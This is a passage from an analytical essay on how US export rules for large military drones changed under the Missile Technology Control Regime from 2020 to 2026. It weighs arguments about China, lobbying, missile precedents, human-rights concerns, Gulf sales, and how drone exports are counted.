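The analogy with criminal law helps Ford less on how a presumption can be rebutted. A prosecutor overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence about one defendant, and no court could declare it overcome in advance for a whole class of people. The 2020 policy comes close to doing that for a class of drones. The policy also has to fit guidelines that allow Category I exports only on rare occasions and call for particular restraint "regardless of their purpose", a phrase that Alberque and Wright quote. That phrase weakens one of the Commerce Department's reasons for the change, that these drones are widely used for surveillance and commercial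 work. Ford's argument that slow drones make poor nuclear delivery vehicles is stronger, because it concerns what the aircraft can do. But the annex contains no speed test, and the United States had just tried for more than two years to add one, without success.

Ford's best answer is that the class-wide finding settles only the presumption. Officials still assess each buyer against the guidelines' nonproliferation factors, and they could approve so few sales that Category I exports remained rare. Yet the White House said that it was "opening the expanding UAS market to United States industry", and the policy could not do much for the industry while keeping those exports rare. National discretion makes it hard to call the policy a breach, but a standing exception meant to increase sales fits badly with the words "rare occasions".

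### China in the American case

In its statement, the White House complained that outdated standards gave "an unfair advantage to countries outside of the MTCR" and left allies with inferior technology. It did not name China, but other officials did. Ford wrote that nobody had meant the regime to be a marketing tool for "missile brokers such as the PRC or Iran". R. Clarke Cooper, the assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, cited the spread of drone technology, "particularly by China", in a statement that Kimball quotes. Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told The Washington Times (2020) that other countries' restraint had helped the Chinese military build up its arms industry and form defence ties with traditional US partners.

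Ford (2019), in *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, had already turned the commercial complaint into an argument about proliferation. He said that large drones were spreading anyway because suppliers outside the regime were selling them, and that those suppliers seldom vetted buyers as carefully as members did. He argued that every sale that moved to a more careful supplier would therefore help nonproliferation.

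This argument works only if buyers switch suppliers and American officials stay strict. Stohl doubted that buyers would switch. Kimball quotes her as saying that the change would not open markets that China or Israel already dominated, and that demand was moving towards smaller drones outside Category I. The CH-4B, one of the main Chinese successes, is probably a Category II drone, which supports her view. Ford also wrote that non-members were free to sell whatever they wished, which ignores China's 1992 promise to follow the guidelines.

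Drone Wars wanted diplomats to hold China to its pledges instead of loosening the rules for everyone. Holding China to them would have been difficult. Van Diepen, who had spent much of his career pressing Beijing over missile exports, said the prospect of MTCR membership had not been enough to make China control its suppliers properly. He thought Washington would have to put nonproliferation ahead of other parts of its relationship with China and impose meaningful sanctions on the companies involved.

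American manufacturers and at least one foreign buyer had also promoted the change. *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules* (Summers, 2020) cites a finding that General Atomics' drone division spent at least $270,000 lobbying on the MTCR's drone guidelines between April and June 2020. The UAE, which had bought Chinese Wing Loongs, funded the 2017 CNAS report that recommended selling American drones to close partners. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, wrote to the think tank that the report would "help push the debate in the right direction". CNAS denied that the UAE had influenced its conclusions.

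### The objections

Van Diepen had warned in February 2018, before the formal proposal, that looser rules for drones could set a precedent for missiles. The MTCR exempts crewed aircraft, and supporters of the change argued that large drones now did the same conventional work. But Category I missiles were taking on such work too. China was assigning many conventionally armed ballistic missiles to tasks usually given to aircraft, and Iran seemed to be following. A government that wanted to export such missiles could use the same argument. Van Diepen did not rule out a change for drones, but he valued the consensus rule, however frustrating, because it forced members to think through unintended consequences.

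Ford replied that the policy would change nothing for cruise missiles or other fast systems. That answers the worry about American exports under this policy, but another member could still use its own national discretion to exempt a different class of weapon. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) reports that critics raised this danger before the decision. In October 2021 SIPRI warned that an American decision to export Tomahawks risked "further undermining" the norm of restraint. Alberque and Wright thought that recent waivers and unilateral reinterpretations were likely the start of a broader move away from the presumption of denial. The weakening that Van Diepen feared had spread to missiles within about a year, though none of this shows that the drone decision led to the Tomahawk exports.

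Stohl objected mainly to the buyers. She wrote that the administration was ignoring their human rights records and patterns of misuse for short-term economic gain, and was dismantling agreements that encouraged restraint. Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the decision "reckless" for similar reasons. Kimball pointed to Saudi Arabia and the UAE as likely beneficiaries, despite their air strikes on civilian targets in Yemen. Cooper answered that Washington would still review each sale and make sure that buyers used the drones responsibly.

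The MTCR's presumption of denial applied to Category I drones no matter how well the buyer treated civilians, since the MTCR was not a human rights agreement. But in practice the presumption had slowed sales to governments that Stohl and Menendez distrusted. Without it, the protection they wanted depended almost entirely on how strictly each administration reviewed its own arms sales.

Horowitz agreed that the rules needed loosening. He told Mehta and Insinna that treating drones as missiles "doesn't work" and had helped China win a significant share of the market, including among US partners. But he questioned the speed test, which solved the problem for the drones of 2020 but might cause trouble as faster ones appeared. An uncrewed jet as fast as a fighter would still face the presumption of denial. In 2017 he had been more favorable to a speed limit, calling it "a good practical solution"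 to the extent that it avoided the larger problem.

Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* goes further than Horowitz and argues that no adjustment of speed, range or payload can undo the harm of including drones in the regime at all. The State Department moved in this direction in September 2025, when it announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

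The technical case for loosening the rules was fairly strong for nuclear weapons. RAND had played down the danger of drones being converted into cruise missiles, and the Congressional Research Service adds that it is unclear whether any country is trying to acquire them for that purpose. Experts generally consider faster delivery vehicles more effective, so the speed limit makes some sense. The limit is less reassuring for chemical and biological agents, because a slow aircraft can spray an aerosol well.

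### Reactions in Beijing and Moscow

On 4 August 2020, China criticised the decision when asked about the anniversary of the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty, which had banned American and Russian ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 4, 2020* (2020), Wang said that the loosening of drone export standards, the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty and other steps had together damaged strategic stability and shown that Washington was seeking "military hegemony". He did not mention China's own drone exports or respond to the American claim that China had profited from the old rules.

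Russia took over the MTCR's rotating chair in 2021 and hosted that October's plenary in Sochi. Speaking there, Ryabkov (2021, *Address by Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation*) called for a legally binding global agreement on missile proliferation and suggested fast-track MTCR admission for countries that possess missiles. He criticised states that replace international law with a "rule-based world order", but did not mention drones or the American decision.

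## Changes since 2020 and who sells armed drones now

### Why the 2020 policy settled little

The Biden administration kept the 2020 drone policy, including its 800 km/h test, according to the Congressional Research Service. Complaints about the policy also continued. Tom Karako of CSIS, who wants much looser rules, thinks it was poorly carried out. The Trump White House left the detailed guidance to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, whose process added delay and conditions to export requests. Karako credits the policy mainly with easing the limits on blimps, high-altitude balloons and drones with rotors, although the Reaper was also slow enough to qualify.

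By 2022, the United States had approved Reaper exports to the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands, all European allies. In a second paper for the Mitchell Institute, published that year, Heather Penney again called for drones to be defined as aircraft, this time by the State and Defense departments. She also urged the departments to persuade the other MTCR members to drop drones from the regime.

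Penney's new argument was that the American military controls no other aircraft as closely as the Reaper. A strike involves a pilot, a sensor operator, a team of intelligence analysts, and an operations centre with its own lawyers, and a "no" at any level stops it. This is a good answer to people who imagine that armed drones choose their own targets, but a weaker one to worries about exports, because the US Air Force's lawyers and analysts do not come with the aircraft. Penney partly allowed for this by recommending stronger end-use agreements and better monitoring of buyers.

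### The January 2025 memorandum

President Biden signed a memorandum on missile exports on 3 January 2025, seventeen days before leaving office. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it took effect immediately and that the government did not release the full text. The White House's public summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), promises more flexibility in reviewing exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to "certain partners with strong export control systems", but does not name them.

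The memorandum based export decisions on the buyer, whereas the 2020 policy had based them on the type of aircraft. The memorandum could therefore help a sale of Tomahawks to Australia, which the 2020 policy did not because it excluded cruise missiles. A Gulf monarchy seeking Reapers might not benefit from the memorandum, since it might not count as a partner with strong export controls, but the Reaper already passed the 2020 policy's speed test.

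The memorandum kept the presumption of denial and told officials when they could treat it as overcome. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had both recently worked on the National Security Council, defend it in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They say long reviews had convinced companies and foreign governments that the United States was in effect refusing all Category I exports, so preparing an application seemed a waste of money. Clear guidance was supposed to bring those applicants back. Karako thought the memorandum could in principle allow more transfers than either Trump policy because it covered missiles as well as drones. He could not tell whether officials had meaningfully applied it.

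The memorandum excluded "complete production facilities" containing everything needed to build a Category I system independently. That wording may leave room for helping a partner make some of the parts. Van Diepen reads it more strictly in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, as reaffirming the MTCR's absolute ban.

Van Diepen, the former official who had opposed a drone exemption in 2018, disliked most of the rest. He said the memorandum apparently ended a traditional US ban on Category I exports to countries outside the regime. He predicted that other governments would use their national discretion to arm their friends, including some US adversaries, and that US technology would help foreign firms compete with American ones.

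Vaddi and Craft reply that many of the likely recipients belong to the MTCR or already follow its guidelines, and that separate agreements would still protect sensitive technology. They add that North Korea and Iran built large arsenals outside the regime and now supply Russia. This shows that the MTCR cannot stop determined outsiders. Van Diepen, however, was concerned about governments that have so far held back, and Iran's example is weak evidence about them. Vaddi and Craft are more persuasive when they argue that better conventional missiles might reduce the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to develop nuclear weapons, but that argument has little to do with selling Reapers in the Gulf.

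### Drones reviewed like fighters

The second Trump administration loosened drone export rules further. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters. The Reuters report *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) says that the F-16 is the model for these reviews and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved the change.

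| Question | July 2020 policy | September 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a speed limit? | Yes, the drone must fly slower than 800 km/h | None announced |
| Does the presumption of denial apply? | Only to faster drones and cruise missiles | Not to drones, as Karako reads it |
| What governs the review? | The MTCR guidelines, with slower drones treated as Category II | The US Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, case by case |
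| What is excluded or unclear? | Cruise missiles are excluded | The treatment of one-way attack drones is unclear |

Dropping the speed limit addresses Michael Horowitz's complaint that the 2020 test would cause problems as drones got faster. Vaddi and Craft had cited the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, as an example. But the new policy's scope is not entirely clear. Karako writes in his paper that it covers "certain" drones, but he said in a CSIS discussion nine days after the announcement that it covered all of them. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) lists the exact technical limits among the open questions.

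The Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, the general US policy on selling weapons, directs officials to weigh national security, regional stability, proliferation, human rights, compliance with the law of war and the risk that someone will misuse or divert the weapons. Officials therefore formally consider a buyer's treatment of civilians when they review a sale.

The announcement did not change the MTCR's text, the US munitions list or the arms-export regulations. The State Department called the MTCR "an important component of U.S. national security policy". Stone and Catchpole write that General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril can now have their drones treated as "foreign military sales", in which the US government sells the weapons itself. The 2018 policy had let companies bypass this slow channel for some drones. Comparing drones to fighters will speed up sales only if the government channel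 also gets faster, which a separate executive order in April 2025 was meant to achieve.

American officials again justified the change by pointing to competitors. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", a remark that Kuramitsu quotes. In a note to congressional committees on 3 September, the State Department had promised faster decisions and "new markets for the U.S." Adding Turkey changed the argument. Officials had presented Chinese drones as a way for a rival power to gain influence over American partners, but Turkey is a NATO ally and an MTCR member, so losing sales to it is mainly a commercial problem.

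### Reactions to the September change

Karako called the new policy "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". He agrees that drones are aircraft, but he wants the same treatment for missiles and would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies. He supports a bill in Congress that would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members, major non-NATO allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. The bill would cover at least one buyer of Chinese drones, Jordan, which is a major non-NATO ally.

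In 2018 Van Diepen warned that an exemption for drones would become an argument for exempting missiles. Karako now makes that argument openly. At the discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), he showed a photograph of Australian and Japanese flags hanging above the Tomahawk assembly line in Tucson, Arizona, and said he would put it on his wall. Whether this bears out Van Diepen's warning depends on one's view of supplying Tomahawks to Australia and Japan, which Karako sees as a way to deter China without more nuclear weapons. It is harder to explain why other MTCR members should not supply missiles to their own friends.

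Before the announcement, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the reinterpretation "would be a mistake", Wilkins reports in *Trump to Sidestep Cold War Arms Control Treaty to Sell More Drones*. Some supporters also had doubts. Dent and Rumley (2025), who both used to work in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, call the revision "long overdue" in *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* and expect more Reaper sales to crowd out China. But they note that the administration had not said which drones it would sell or to whom, and they ask for strict nonproliferation terms and close oversight of buyers. They are especially worried that adversaries will get hold of American technology.

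That worry also weakens one of Karako's examples. He writes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones when Russia invaded in February 2022 because of MTCR restrictions on American ones. But by then the speed test had already lifted the presumption of denial from the Reaper. Reuters reported that Washington still refused to sell or donate large drones to Kyiv because it feared Russia would capture their technology, a concern that treating drones as aircraft does not address.

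### American announcements in 2026

Most of the new American drone rules in 2026 dealt with commercial aircraft. In January, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) eased the Commerce Department's controls on some civil drones. Exporters of certain long-range crop sprayers and cargo drones on the missile-technology list could use a licence exception that requires notification and reporting, according to DroneXL (2026). This loosened how the United States applies the MTCR, but only for civil drones.

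In February President Trump issued an executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*. IGCC's *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (2026) describes its central idea as using foreign purchases to build up American arms factories while getting allies to spend more on their own defence. The order also tells officials to develop a way of alerting allies to upcoming contracts and deadlines. This could matter more than another reinterpretation of the MTCR to a buyer who turned to China because American sales took too long.

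On August 13 the Commerce Department issued a final rule on commercial drones, and Trump imposed tariffs on imported ones (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls*, 2026). CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) gives the details. The rule raised the flight time at which national-security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours, the same figure China adopted in its export rules that autumn. It also tightened controls on exports to some countries, especially those under sanctions or embargoes. The tariff is 100 percent on drones weighing 25 kg or more and 25 percent on smaller ones and on components, with lower rates for several allies. These measures help American makers of small drones but do not change the Reaper's position.

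Five days later, on 18 August, the White House addressed the MTCR in its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the first White House document with that title since 1995 (Willrich, *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, 2026). A short passage on missile controls says that further reforms to how the administration implements the regime "may be appropriate" so that close allies and partners can contribute more to the common defence, with "adequate protections" still in place.

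That sentence contains no new policy. It bases the case for reform on what allies can contribute and does not mention Chinese competition, the reason officials gave for drone reform in 2020 and 2025. In July, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, had similarly proposed easier arms trade within a trusted group of close allies.

### What the Gulf states, Iraq and Jordan have ordered

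An American drone sale has several stages that news reports often don't distinguish. A foreign government asks for the aircraft. The State Department approves a possible sale and notifies Congress. The two governments then sign an agreement, and delivery can take years after that.

A proposed sale to the UAE was the first big test of the 2020 policy. In November 2020 the State Department notified Congress of a possible sale of up to 18 MQ-9Bs, a newer model of the Reaper, for about $3 billion, in a package with 50 F-35 fighters. The UAE reportedly signed a deal for the aircraft on the last day of Trump's first term. In December 2021 it suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could operate the aircraft, and cost. In September 2025 Stone and Catchpole still listed the UAE among the countries that had struggled to get the best American drones.

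The 2020 policy had already set aside the presumption of denial, so that presumption cannot explain why the sale stalled. The F-35s in the package went through an ordinary fighter review and stalled together with the drones. If a government objects to American conditions on fighters, it may well object to similar ones on drones.

Dent and Rumley report that Washington approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar in March 2025, and in May the White House announced an agreement worth nearly $2 billion. Both steps came before the September reinterpretation, so Washington could already sell large armed drones to a Gulf monarchy outside the MTCR when it wanted to.

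Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in spring 2025. Reuters said the September policy "unlocks" the sale, which was still only a request at that point but could become part of a $142 billion arms deal announced in May. The request is larger than Alden and colleagues' count of the kingdom's Chinese drones, and more than twenty times the number of armed drones that the United States delivered worldwide in 2014–18. If the Saudis receive even half of the drones they requested, American drones will make up a much larger part of their fleet than when Hunter wrote his letters.

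Saudi Arabia has also continued to work with China on drones. Dent and Rumley point to a joint venture that Chinese and Saudi firms set up in 2022 to make military drones in the kingdom. The United States would find that hard to match for large drones, because the MTCR still bans exports of their production facilities, such as a Reaper factory. A buyer that mainly wants its own drone industry therefore has a reason to keep working with China, whatever happens to the presumption of denial.

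Iraq has reportedly ordered CASC's CH-5, even though most of its CH-4s were unfit for full service in 2019. A reported order is weaker evidence than a published contract and does not show that any aircraft have arrived. If the sale is completed, it will matter more to the American argument than the CH-4 sales did, because the CH-5 is clearly in Category I.

Jordan, where the argument began, was not among the prospective buyers that Reuters or Dent and Rumley named in September 2025.

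### Turkey and the problem of counting

At the CSIS discussion, Kari Bingen, who directs the centre's aerospace security work, named China, Turkey and Iran as the leading exporters of armed drones. Penney wrote in 2022 that China had exported more of them than any other country since 2014. Neither separates CASC's exports from AVIC's, so neither gives a current share for the Caihong series. ChinaPower's figure for the series ends in 2018.

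Turkey's success is hard to reconcile with the claim that the MTCR gave the market to countries outside it. As Wilkins notes, Turkey is a member of the regime and sells drones light enough to avoid the limits on the Reaper. American companies could have done the same. Looser rules for Category I drones help General Atomics sell Reapers, but they do little to attract a government that wants something smaller and cheaper. Rachel Stohl made much the same point about demand in 2020. A Turkish sale may also keep a partner from buying a Chinese drone, which would help Washington limit Chinese influence but would not help American exports.

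Counts of how many countries have armed drones vary widely with the definition. Penney writes that more than three dozen militaries had large armed drones by 2019, while Horowitz and colleagues' figures for that year come to 21 countries.

A newer figure, from press coverage in October 2026, put the United States and Iran together at 86 percent of military drone exports, with most of the aircraft going to Ukraine and Russia. That leaves at most 14 percent for China, Turkey, Israel and everyone else, but it doesn't establish that China has lost the market it won after 2014, because the figure may include a different kind of drone. SIPRI's figures for 2014–18 counted armed drones, which here means reusable aircraft like the CH-4 and the Reaper. Iran's best-known drone in Russian service is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone. An army at war can use up more one-way drones in a week than the number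 of armed drones China exported in those five years, so including them could shrink China's share even if its own sales hadn't fallen.

Reapers probably make up little of the American part of the 86 percent, too. As late as September 2025 the United States was not supplying large drones to Ukraine, so most of the drones it sent there must have been smaller or expendable. If the new count includes such weapons, China's share could fall sharply even with its sales of CH-4s and Wing Loongs unchanged.
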